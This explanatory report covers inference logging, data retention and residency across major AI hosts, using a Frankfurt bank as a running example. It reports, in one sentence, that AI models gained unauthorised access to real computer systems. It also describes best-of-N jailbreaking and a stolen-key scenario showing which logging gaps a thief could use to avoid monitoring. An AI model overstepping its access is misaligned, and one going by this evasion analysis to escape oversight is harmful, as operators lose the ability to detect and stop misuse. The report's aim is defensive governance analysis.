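# Where AI inference runs and who can inspect its logs

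## What an inference log records and who uses it

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer or an action. A question to a chatbot sets off one inference. An AI agent, a program that lets a model work through a task by itself, may set off hundreds. An inference log is any stored record of this use. Some logs hold the whole exchange. Others hold only a time, an account number and the amount of text processed, which don't reveal what anyone asked. The information in logs is usually divided into content, which is what someone asked and what the model answered or did, and metadata, which is information about the use, such as who made the request, when, from where, and how suspicious an automated check rated it.

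Developers search these records for misuse, and investigators use them to reconstruct incidents. When companies argue in writing for releasing a model, they often assume that someone has the records and is looking at them. Who that might be depends on how the customer bought the model. The developer is the company that made the model, the host is the company whose machines run it, and the customer is the organisation that uses it or builds on it. One company can be both developer and host. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, also counts the end user and anyone who modifies the model or builds software around it as separate parties, because any of them might be the one misbehaving.

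### One request from a bank in Frankfurt

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt gives its programmers Claude Code, a coding agent from the US developer Anthropic. The bank buys access to the underlying model from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, and has chosen a European region. The AWS service it uses, Bedrock, runs models from several developers on AWS machines. The services and settings in this example are real and are described as they stood in autumn 2026.

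When a programmer asks Claude Code, running on her laptop, why a payments test keeps failing, the first record appears there. Claude Code saves a plain-text transcript of each session to disk so that she can resume the work later, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

The bank can also have every copy of the agent send a feed of events to a server the bank chooses. The events Anthropic lists include each prompt, each request to the model with its estimated cost, each tool call (such as running a command or editing a file) and each decision to allow or refuse a tool. A shared identifier links these events to the prompt that triggered them. The feed is off until the customer configures it, and by default it omits most of the content. It shows that the agent ran a shell command but not which one, and it gives the length of a prompt but not the text. A session through Bedrock involves no Claude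 account, so its events carry an installation number and a session number but don't identify the employee. The bank has to add identities itself or put a gateway between its programmers and the model. In the version AWS describes, staff sign in with their corporate identity and only the gateway holds the cloud credential.

The request then goes to AWS with the programmer's question and whatever code and command output the agent has gathered. CloudTrail, AWS's audit service, records the metadata. A sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes the user name, access key ID, caller's IP address, time and model. If the answer is streamed, a second entry adds the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the region where the model ran. In AWS's sample, a call with 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens was sent to the Oregon region and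 ran in Virginia.

None of that includes what the programmer wrote. AWS can record the text in a separate model invocation log, which contains the full request, the full response and the caller's identity, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. This log is off by default. Once the bank turns it on, AWS delivers it to storage in the bank's own account and region.

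AWS may also keep a copy for its own purposes, depending on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood in early November 2026, the company keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically. A classifier scores the text for signs of misuse, and AWS staff may read whatever it flags. Customers who qualify for a new Anthropic scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, are exempt until the end of 2026, and a large bank might well qualify. AWS keeps only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, and nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS counts tokens for billing whatever the model, so its invoices also provide a rough record of use.

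Claude Code sends very little to Anthropic when the model runs on Bedrock, where usage metrics and error reports are off by default. One of the exceptions is a safety check that sends Anthropic the name of a website, and nothing else, to compare with a blocklist before the agent opens a page. This check runs whichever company hosts the model.

Another log records who opened the logs. Where Anthropic holds customers' prompts itself, every instance of human access goes into a log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The bank can build something similar for its own files. Bhatnagar's *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation* sets up a second storage area to hold records of reads and deletions in the first.

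### Application records and abuse-monitoring logs

A provider can store the same prompt twice for different reasons. In its developer guide, OpenAI distinguishes application state from abuse-monitoring logs. Application state is data that OpenAI saves because a feature needs it, such as a conversation that a customer's software will reopen later. Abuse-monitoring logs are records that OpenAI generates to enforce its usage policies. They may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as a classifier's output.

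Each kind of record has its own setting. Telling Bedrock not to store a response turns off only the application record. AWS warns that some models may still retain the data for safety review. If they do, the customer cannot retrieve that copy. Conversely, an OpenAI customer approved for Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps its stored conversations, while OpenAI leaves the customer's content out of the monitoring logs, apart from some images and files.

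In the Frankfurt example, the transcript, the event feed, the CloudTrail entries and the invocation log serve the bank. The copy of Fable traffic serves AWS and, indirectly, Anthropic, which requires human review as a condition of access to the model.

### Real-time checks and offline monitoring

A real-time check runs while the request is in progress. A classifier scores the prompt, or the answer as it is generated, and the service lets it through or stops it. The check doesn't require storing anything, so Anthropic's *Covered Models* can promise that the company's real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, including traffic from customers whose prompts it does not keep.

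Offline monitoring is the later analysis of stored logs, often across many requests or accounts. It happens too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can find patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A check that looks at each variation alone may miss the one that succeeds, but the attack is much easier to recognise when all the variations are seen together. Anthropic already listed the two methods as separate layers of defence in a May 2025 safety report.

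An intermediate option is for a host to discard every prompt but keep the classifier's scores. The host could then count how often an account came close to the classifier's threshold, but it could not reread the prompts, so it would have trouble telling an attacker from a hospital's toxicology department.

### Who wants the records

The developer wants to find accounts that misuse its model and learn how they got around the safeguards. The host wants to protect its own service and enforce the conditions that developers attach to their models. Heim and colleagues argued that companies renting out computing power can act for regulators as record-keepers and enforcers. Ansari later extended this argument to inference, which would give hosts another reason to keep logs. The customer uses logs to debug, control costs, and answer auditors' questions, such as which employee let an agent change the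 payments code.

People outside the contract hold none of these records and have to obtain them. A banking regulator may want to see that the bank can account for what its software did. Police want leads and evidence, and they receive some without asking, since AWS may report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house. A litigant may need to prove what a model told somebody, or when a company knew something. An independent investigator wants to test a company's account of an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* afterwards carried a notice that the company was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

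### Holding, reading and acting

Discussions of "access to logs" tend to conflate holding a log, reading it and acting on it. A party holds a log if it controls the storage where the file is kept. Reading the log requires permission and sometimes an encryption key. Acting on it means responding to what it shows by blocking a request, cancelling an API key or closing an account.

Who could see customers' prompts and outputs from Fable 5 on Bedrock changed within months, although the model and the company running it stayed the same. At the launch in June 2026, customers had to agree that AWS would share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days' retention and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) and AWS's own announcement. By early November, AWS held and reviewed the data, and Anthropic received neither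 prompts nor outputs. AWS (2026) also offers the same model through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself.

Not every employee of a company that holds logs can read them. In 2025 Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, restricted human review to authorised employees on secured workstations, with a manager's approval for each access. For resources in the European Economic Area, those employees also had to be located there.

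AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the terms or fails to answer its questions. Anthropic can ban accounts, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million bans between July and December 2025. The bank can act fastest, by canceling its own key, but only if it knows that something is wrong.

### A thief with the bank's key

Suppose a thief steals the access key that the bank's agents use to reach Bedrock. He installs Claude Code on his own machine, connects it to Bedrock with the bank's key, and uses it to try to break into the bank. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar thefts, in which criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys during several intrusions and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

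Help Net Security wrote in September 2026 that a stolen key is hard to spot because each request looks ordinary on its own. The Frankfurt case is harder to spot than most because banks pay people to attack their own systems as a test, so a request to probe the bank's network from the bank's account looks much like authorised work. A classifier might therefore not flag it. If it did, a human reviewer at AWS would still have to ask the bank whether it had ordered a test.

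The bank is therefore best placed to recognise the theft, but its most detailed records, the transcript and the event feed, are useless here. They come from the copy of the agent that does the work, which is on the thief's machine, where the bank's settings do not apply. The bank is left with what AWS records under its account. CloudTrail would show an unfamiliar internet address and perhaps odd hours. GuardDuty, an optional AWS service, searches CloudTrail's entries for suspicious behaviour, such as a user who logs in from a new place and removes safety filters. The invocation log, if the bank had switched it on, would contain the thief's instructions in full, but somebody would have to search it. Anthropic likewise leaves the detection of anomalies in Claude Code's event feed to the customer's own security systems.

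Even these records have a hole in them. Bedrock has two entry points, and AWS captures invocation logs only at the older one. At the newer one the metadata trail of inference calls is off as well until the customer enables it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. If the stolen key works at both, a thief who picks the newer entrance could leave the bank with little besides a larger bill. (The bank's ordinary defences might catch the break-in itself, of course, without revealing that an AI agent was behind it or whose account was paying for it.)

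AWS could notice one internet address using several customers' keys, which no single customer could. If the thief uses Fable 5.1 and the bank has no exemption, AWS also has weeks of prompts to analyse together. But if the key also gives him access to Opus 4.8, he can use that instead and leave AWS no stored content. This is plausible, because all the misuse in Anthropic's September report, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. If AWS becomes suspicious, it writes to the email address on the bank's account, and the outcome then depends on who reads that mailbox.

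Anthropic knows more than the other two about how criminals use its models, but in this arrangement it would see almost nothing. AWS tells customers that Anthropic can't access the model deployment accounts in which Bedrock runs its models. Anthropic might receive the names of websites that the thief's agent opens, unless he turns that check off. The regulator, the police and any future litigant would learn of the attack only when somebody told them.

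Even developers often learn about misuse of their models from someone else. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key (a password for programs) and were using models outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out.

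## What it means to say where inference runs

When the bank in Frankfurt chose a European region, it chose where AWS would run the model. It did not choose where AWS's employees work, who holds the keys to any stored prompts, or which country's courts can give AWS orders. People use the word "where" for all of these, so a sentence like "our AI runs in Europe" can be true in one sense and false in another. (The terms described here are those of autumn 2026, except where another date appears.)

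### Five senses of "where"

In the most literal sense, inference runs where the chips are. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the GPUs that process a given request are in a particular building. The text has to be there too, in a form the model can process, if only for a few seconds.

A provider can store data in a different place from where it runs the model. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two independent location settings for the company's own API, the interface through which customers' programs call its models. One controls where the model runs and can be set to "us" or "global". The other controls where Anthropic stores the data, and so far the only choice is the United States. By default, traffic may go to Europe, Asia or Australia as well as the US, according to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*. A company in Ohio could therefore get an answer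 computed in Asia and stored in the US.

The people who can read the data may be in yet another country. Microsoft says its staff use virtual desktops to reach pseudonymised personal data (data with direct identifiers replaced) in its European systems. The desktops run on machines inside the EU, and no data persists outside it. An engineer on another continent could see the data on a screen while every stored copy stayed in Europe. Microsoft's 2025 rule for reviewing prompts on Azure was stricter because it required reviewers for European resources to be in the European Economic Area (EEA).

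Encryption keys also have a location. OpenAI lets customers encrypt their saved data with keys from their own key-management system, but it connects only to the key services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A German company that uses a different system must first sync its keys to one of those three American clouds. These keys also don't protect text during ordinary computation, because the text must be decrypted before the model can process it.

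Finally, the company that controls the service is subject to some country's law. In August 2026, Amazon began running two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in India, routing requests only among Indian regions such as Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). The chips are in India, but OpenAI and Amazon are both American companies, which matters if a US court orders either of them to hand over data.

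One company can own the machines while another controls the inference. Claude models in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, run on Azure machines, but Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor (the party that handles the data for the customer), according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that automatic safeguards could flag content for Anthropic's reviewers, and that the data could then leave Azure. Foundry also had no European processing zone for Claude. InfoQ quoted an anonymous Reddit user who said that a client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry. The remark concerns only one bank, but a bank that trusted Azure might understandably not trust a second company.

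### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

Data residency is a commitment, by contract or setting, to store certain data in a chosen region. Inference residency is a commitment to run the model's computation there. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the terms in roughly this way. OpenAI sells inference residency for ChatGPT only to customers that already store their data in the same region.

Data localisation is a legal duty to keep data, or a copy of it, inside a country. The duty falls on whoever the law names, often the customer, and a residency product may or may not help to meet it. Press coverage conflates the duty with the product. Rediff's *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (2026), for example, presented OpenAI's new Indian processing as an answer to "data localisation needs". It might be an answer for a firm whose regulator restricts where computation happens.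 But if a rule requires a copy of certain records to stay in India, computing an answer there and then discarding everything would not satisfy it, and the firm would have to keep the copy itself.

Sovereignty is a broader idea that covers how much control foreigners have over the data, the staff and the operation. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that more companies were looking to "sovereign AI" and to open models, whose weights anyone can download, because they wanted guaranteed control of their data. A company that runs an open model on its own machines changes all five answers, whereas a region setting changes one or two and cannot change the provider's nationality.

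### OpenAI's regions

On 23 November 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed ten regions for API customers. Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM), described earlier, leaves most customer content out of OpenAI's monitoring logs. Zero data retention (ZDR) does the same and also stops OpenAI from saving responses for later use, with some exceptions.

| Region | OpenAI stores content there | OpenAI runs models there | Retention terms OpenAI requires |
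|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Default terms allowed |
| Europe (EEA and Switzerland) | Yes | Yes | MAM, ZDR or one of two special arrangements |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | A few models | MAM or ZDR |
| Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Yes | No | MAM or ZDR |

In seven of the ten regions, then, the customer gets only regional storage, and OpenAI may process the content elsewhere and hold it there temporarily. OpenAI promises regional storage only for content that a feature needs to store. When a customer in Seoul with ZDR asks an ordinary question, there is almost nothing to store, so the Korean setting has little effect, and the computation may still happen abroad. The setting does more for a customer who uploads files or submits large batches of requests, because OpenAI has to store those.

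India may belong in a different row. Rediff reported on 12 November that OpenAI had begun processing requests there for its GPT-6 Luna model. Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026), an article from a small outlet that disclosed using AI to prepare it, added that this requires ZDR and that MAM is not enough. Eleven days later, OpenAI's table still listed India as storage only. OpenAI's pages also conflict on the Emirates. The ChatGPT page limits API inference there to GPT-5.2, while the developer table also lists two newer models. Anyone whose legal position depends on such an entry should probably get written confirmation from OpenAI.

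Even where OpenAI runs the model in the region, some data may leave it. The commitment does not cover what OpenAI calls system data, such as account details, billing information and usage statistics. It also does not cover the schema for structured outputs, a template the customer writes to set the format of an answer. If the Frankfurt bank's template had a field called "suspected_launderer", the commitment would cover the model's entry in that field but not the field's name.

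The exceptions for ChatGPT include processing of the content itself. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, inference residency covers work on GPUs, while work on ordinary processors may happen anywhere. OpenAI gives the example of extracting text from an uploaded PDF or Word file. So if a law firm in Paris pays for European inference and uploads a confidential contract, a machine on another continent could extract its full text before a European GPU processes any of it.

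Choosing a region can also change what OpenAI can inspect. A customer in Chicago can restrict processing to the US and stay on the default terms, under which OpenAI's monitoring logs may hold prompts and answers for up to 30 days. A customer that picks any other region needs approval for reduced or special monitoring and must sign a retention amendment. If OpenAI later investigated the Chicago customer and one in Tokyo, it could probably read the Chicago customer's prompts but would have little beyond metadata for the Tokyo customer, apart from images flagged as apparent child abuse material. In Europe, however, the two special arrangements let OpenAI keep some content for safety checks.

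OpenAI chose to sell regional inference and ZDR together outside the US, but the two don't have to be linked. American customers can apply for ZDR too, and Anthropic has separate settings for where a customer's requests may run and whether Anthropic's staff may review them.

### Rerouted requests

GPUs are expensive and demand comes in peaks, so hosts prefer to send each request wherever there is spare capacity. Customers usually pay extra to fix the location. OpenAI and Anthropic each charge 10% more for this on recent models.

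AWS calls its version cross-region inference. The customer sends the request to one region, the source, and AWS picks a destination region from a list. With a European profile, the list includes only regions in Europe. By default, the customer's data stays stored in the source region, but AWS stores the copies it keeps to detect abuse in the destination region, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*. In the Frankfurt case, the bank's own invocation log would be in Frankfurt, while AWS's 30-day copy of a Fable prompt could be in another European country.

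*If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports, from Microsoft's documentation as of September, that when Azure moves a request for an OpenAI model, the store used for abuse monitoring stays in the geography the customer specified. AWS would instead keep the reviewable copy of the same rerouted prompt where the inference ran.

A June 2026 copy of Microsoft's documentation listed three options: processing anywhere, within a data zone, or in a single region. The EU zone included Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members, and Microsoft reserved the right to add regions without notice. AWS can also add regions to its global lists, but its geographic lists stay fixed, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*. By August, Microsoft had reworded the single-region option to promise only that processing would stay within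 the customer's geography, so a request sent to Tokyo might run in Osaka.

An Asia-Pacific zone that opened on 9 July has an even looser boundary. Microsoft allows processing in "any Asia Pacific nation" and does not list the countries. Hamamoto, who works for a Japanese firm that sells AI services, describes an IT manager who had circulated an approval document saying that the zone kept his company's data in Japan. The data was stored in Japan but could be processed elsewhere, so the manager corrected the document. He kept the zone, since restricting processing to Japan would have ruled out most of the models. In Azure's Tokyo region, Hamamoto counted 37 entries for OpenAI models under global routing and five under the pay-as-you-go option that keeps processing in Japan. Customers who reserved capacity in advance could choose from 15, but these did not include the GPT-5.6 family.

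With Google, where a request is processed depends on the endpoint, the address that the customer's software calls. Google Cloud may process requests to a global endpoint anywhere, and it keeps requests to a US or EU multi-region endpoint within that territory. Endpoints named after one place carry different guarantees. For some models Google promises processing in the country concerned, while for others a European endpoint guarantees only processing within the EU. In May 2026 Google Cloud gave no location guarantee for some regional endpoints, including those in the Middle East. TIMEWELL, Hamamoto's employer, found that the list of models a customer can call from Google's Tokyo endpoint differs from the list that Google commits to run in Japan.

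Anthropic's direct API has no option to run inference in Europe or India, so customers who want either must use another host. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* reported that three Claude models can process requests within India through Amazon. In Europe, customers can use Amazon or Google. Whether they can also use Microsoft is less clear, because a table in Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* marks Foundry in Europe as "coming soon", but answers further down the page list it as a European option.

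Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, may store a user's data in one region and run the model in another. From 17 April 2026 Microsoft enabled "flex routing" for customers in the EU and neighbouring countries, according to itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*. Microsoft says the model may run in the United States, Canada or Australia at times of peak demand, while stored data stays in the EU apart from some pseudonymised data. Administrators can turn flex routing off.

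Suppose that on a busy morning an employee in Lyon asks Copilot to summarise a dismissal letter, and the model runs in Canada. Microsoft has kept its promise about storage, because the stored document never left Europe. There was no inference residency, because the customer's settings allowed the request to leave. In the ordinary sense, the letter did leave Europe, since a Canadian machine processed its text. This would comply with a law that requires a copy to stay in the EU, but not with a law against processing abroad. Microsoft, an American company, was in control throughout.

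### What the customer can check

The weakest evidence of where inference runs is a setting. A ChatGPT administrator can see the workspace's configured regions, which show what OpenAI has agreed to do, and Copilot's flex-routing switch shows whether prompts may go to Canada. Neither shows where a particular prompt was processed.

A routing record is better evidence of where inference ran because it concerns one request. Anthropic's API returns the location in a field with each answer. AWS says it records the destination region in CloudTrail, where customers can look it up for 90 days by default. Google Cloud said in 2025 that customers using its global endpoint could neither control nor know the region when sending a request.

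Customers can also block requests to the wrong location. Anthropic's API rejects requests for locations the customer has not allowed, and Azure customers can prevent their staff from creating global deployments. Hamamoto prefers these controls to a written policy, which someone in a hurry will break without noticing.

All of these controls and records depend on the provider's own software, so the customer is trusting the provider's report of where inference runs without measuring it. If AWS had attached the wrong region label to a group of servers, CloudTrail would show the wrong region. There's no particular reason to think that the large cloud providers misreport locations, and they could lose contracts and damage their reputations if they did.

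Timing a chip's reply to a challenge would limit how far away the chip could be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds can be no more than 150*t* km away. If a challenge sent from Frankfurt gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. A chip in Virginia, roughly 6,500 km away, would need at least 43 milliseconds. The test can show that a chip is near but not that it is far, since a slow reply might come from a distant chip or a busy one nearby. The chip also has to sign its reply with a key that never leaves it, or a nearby server could answer in its place. Customers can't get the same result by timing their normal requests, because the first machine to respond is usually a front-end server and not the GPU. Google's global endpoints deliberately end the encrypted connection close to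 the customer, so a quick response there doesn't show where the model is.

Remote attestation would add evidence about the software. The protected hardware signs a statement of which software it is running, and the customer checks the signature before sending any data. This could show that a genuine chip is running an approved program, perhaps one that keeps no logs, but it doesn't by itself show where the chip is. To establish that, somebody would have to record which chip went into which building, or combine the signature with the timing test. Even then, the customer would still need to trust the attested software not to send a copy of the data elsewhere. A dishonest operator is harder to deal with. Ansari considers operators who subvert attestation or lie about which model they are serving, and rates none of his twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service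 itself.

### Models on phones and laptops

On-device inference runs on a chip in the user's device, so its location changes when the user travels. If she flies from Delhi to Singapore, the chip and any data stored on her phone go with her. The provider hasn't rerouted anything, and a region setting can't control where the inference runs. Claude Code is not an example of on-device inference, although people say that it "runs locally", because the agent runs on the programmer's laptop but the model runs in a data centre.

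Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, point out that local inference determines where the computation occurs and little else. They give the example of an assistant that prepares for a meeting by combining calendar entries, emails and drafts. Even if the model never contacts a server, the assistant can infer something not stated in any single source, save it, and later put it in a message to somebody else. It may also pass a hard request to the cloud or send usage data to the company that made it. An employer's administrator or a repair shop might have access to the device, though Chung and Badhe note that the right to manage a device doesn't automatically include the right to read what is on it. The maker of the operating system can change any of this in an update.

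Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, applied their method to four systems: Apple's on-device models, Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, Google's Gemini Nano on Android, and Microsoft Recall, which saves and indexes snapshots of the user's screen. On a scale from 0 to 3, all four scored 1 for limiting the data a feature can reach and 1 for keeping information from different contexts apart. The researchers scored public documentation and did not test the products, so the scores better indicate how much the companies have shown than how private the systems are.

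A developer looking for misuse can see almost nothing of how a model running on a phone is used. Unless the device sends something back, the prompts never reach the developer or a host, so neither can search them for patterns across accounts. For this reason, Ansari treats local use as a gap in what his mechanisms cover. Any stored prompts are on the device, and an investigator who wants them has to start with the person holding it.

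## How long providers keep prompts and answers

Retention means keeping a prompt or an answer after the model has finished processing it. Someone who runs a model on her own phone can delete what it stored, but when the model runs on a company's servers, the company decides how long to keep the text. Providers' terms treat retention separately from training and staff access. OpenAI keeps API customers' text for up to 30 days by default, but since 1 March 2023 it has not trained on that text unless the customer opts in. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission, although it now requires many of those customers to accept retention. A provider can also keep text that its staff are not allowed to read, as OpenAI does under one of its arrangements. How long a provider keeps text is also a separate matter from where it keeps it.

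### OpenAI's options

Under its API terms as of 23 November 2026, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if keeping them is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm.

Application records have separate retention periods. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its main interfaces, saves each response for at least 30 days unless the customer opts out. OpenAI keeps stored conversations until the customer deletes them.

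Customers can reduce what OpenAI keeps by using Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM) or zero data retention (ZDR). MAM covers only the monitoring logs, while ZDR also stops OpenAI from saving replies, even if the customer's software sends a request to save them.

A customer needs OpenAI's approval for either one and must accept additional requirements. OpenAI's guide gives no criteria for approval and refers applicants to the sales team. Approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies, which makes sense because OpenAI will have much less to look at. They can also set the control, or turn it off, for each project separately, so a company that says "we have ZDR" may have it for only some of its traffic.

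OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for MAM or ZDR for a particular customer, after notifying that customer in writing. It then uses one of two other arrangements:

- Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Its staff may not review the content unless the law requires it. For at least one interface, OpenAI says that it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests.
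- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep only what its classifiers flag, but its staff may read that. OpenAI can impose this only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

If a law firm is preparing the defence in a poisoning trial, its questions about toxic doses might well trigger a classifier. Under Private Retention, OpenAI could hold those questions along with more of the firm's harmless text, but nobody would normally read any of it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI would hold less, but a reviewer could read the questions about poison, which are probably the ones the firm most wants to keep confidential.

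A newer version of ZDR adds automated safety monitoring and requires the customer to provide the storage.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

The best-known exception to ZDR is for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them. If a classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to check, regardless of the customer's retention setting. The classifier can be wrong, so OpenAI could keep a clinical photograph from a children's hospital that has ZDR, and a person could look at it.

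AWS reserves a similar right on Bedrock, where it may store and review a flagged input or output to determine whether it is abuse material. Elsewhere, AWS says its zero-retention mode writes no request or response data to durable storage, without mentioning this exception.

Other exceptions come from features that need storage to work. At OpenAI, these include uploaded files, batches of requests, fine-tuning jobs (which adapt a model to a customer's examples) and stored conversations. ZDR does not cover these features, even for accounts that have it. A contract uploaded as a file, for example, may stay with OpenAI until someone deletes it or the file's expiry date passes.

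Some copies last a day or less, so an investigator who arrived a week later would not find them. OpenAI keeps spoken replies for an hour so that a conversation can continue, and the result of a background job for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. It may also keep a cache for up to 24 hours on the machine that holds the GPU. The cache contains encrypted numbers that the model computed while processing a prompt, so that it doesn't have to compute them again if the next request begins with the same text.

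ZDR also leaves metadata, so the provider may still have a record of when an account was used, how much, and perhaps how suspicious its requests looked. If the customer connects the model to another company's tools, that company's retention policy applies to the data it receives.

### Anthropic's rule for covered models

Until June 2026, a business with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement could use Anthropic's generally available models without Anthropic storing its prompts. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5. It designated both as "covered models", its term for models whose greater capabilities make misuse more dangerous. For these models, Anthropic required data to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. The first version of this rule offered no ZDR option.

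The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, or for businesses without ZDR. According to Anthropic, a business with ZDR could turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. The business could also use older models as before. Anthropic automatically deletes the retained text after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it, it is needed for a safety investigation, or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

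InfoQ reported that on 12 June AWS announced Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access to the models, citing an unrelated US export control directive. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 31 August it added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to the list of covered models.

A day later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the retained data in their own cloud storage. Until the scheme was ready, eligible customers could have ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic extended this temporary exemption to Fable 5.2 when it added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on 9 November. The exemption does not cover any of the Mythos models.

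As of early December 2026, 30-day retention is still the default for covered models, and customers must qualify for ZDR. Anthropic intends it for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult for Anthropic to hold their data. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts customers it considers eligible, and others can apply. The exemption covers a customer's own internal business applications, so the Frankfurt bank could seek it for its programmers, but a chatbot for the bank's depositors would probably fall outside it. Anthropic says certain products built on Claude may pass the option on to their own business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

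On Bedrock, the exemption for Fable 5 and 5.1 ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all of these customers' traffic to those models for up to 30 days. Anthropic says only that the option is temporary. Under AWS's published terms, a bank that has relied on the exemption since September would return to ordinary retention if its customer-held storage isn't working by New Year's Day.

### Who holds the copy

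Anthropic's retention rule applies wherever a covered model is sold, but how the customer accesses the model determines which company keeps the prompts and answers. On Bedrock, AWS now keeps them and does any human review, though the terms were different in June.

AWS told customers in its 9 June launch announcement for Fable 5 that after they opted in, their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS changed its Service Terms the same day, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The 1 June version already allowed Bedrock to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The 9 June version added a requirement that customers using certain Anthropic models consent to the transfer of their content and associated metadata to Anthropic. That clause was still there on 20 August, but ConductAtlas found that AWS removed it in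 the 1 September version.

Anthropic's description did not match the contract. A version of its retention article written before Fable 5.1 came out already told Bedrock customers that "retained data stays in AWS", according to Anthropic. A compliance officer who checked with both companies that summer could have got opposite answers. The contract was the safer guide because it allowed AWS to send the data, whether or not AWS did so. AWS now says that it does not share content with model providers "today", and that the old sharing setting does not cause such sharing. This does not establish how much data, if any, Anthropic received before September.

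The June terms upset customers who had chosen Bedrock because AWS stood between them and the developers. *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, an article from the security research firm Securosis, says "The broker is now a passthrough". InfoQ quoted a German user who called the change "a deal breaker". It also reported that the data-sharing setting went live at the same time as the models, so security teams had no chance to block it beforehand.

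Today the Frankfurt bank must choose the "aws_review" mode before anyone there can use Fable, unless it has the exemption. If it has chosen zero retention instead, Bedrock rejects the request with an error. The bank can enforce zero retention across its whole organisation, but it then loses access to Fable. Allowing review doesn't expose its other work, because AWS applies each model's own requirement. The setting applies to one region at a time, so the bank needs to check it in every region it uses.

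Anthropic says Google Cloud customers must enable retention to use covered models, and that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. In Microsoft Foundry, the retention setting applies to a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) has to create a separate subscription for these models. Anthropic doesn't similarly assure Foundry customers that the data stays with Microsoft. Because Anthropic operates the inference in Foundry, custody may not work as it does on Bedrock.

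The table compares the terms that apply without the temporary exemption. "Fable" means the generally available covered models. The Google and Microsoft rows give Anthropic's description of those routes.

| Service or setting | Date of terms | Prompts and answers kept | Holder | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | 23 November 2026 | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs | OpenAI | Not excluded |
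| OpenAI API, MAM | 23 November 2026 | None in monitoring logs, but saved responses remain | OpenAI | Images flagged as possible child abuse |
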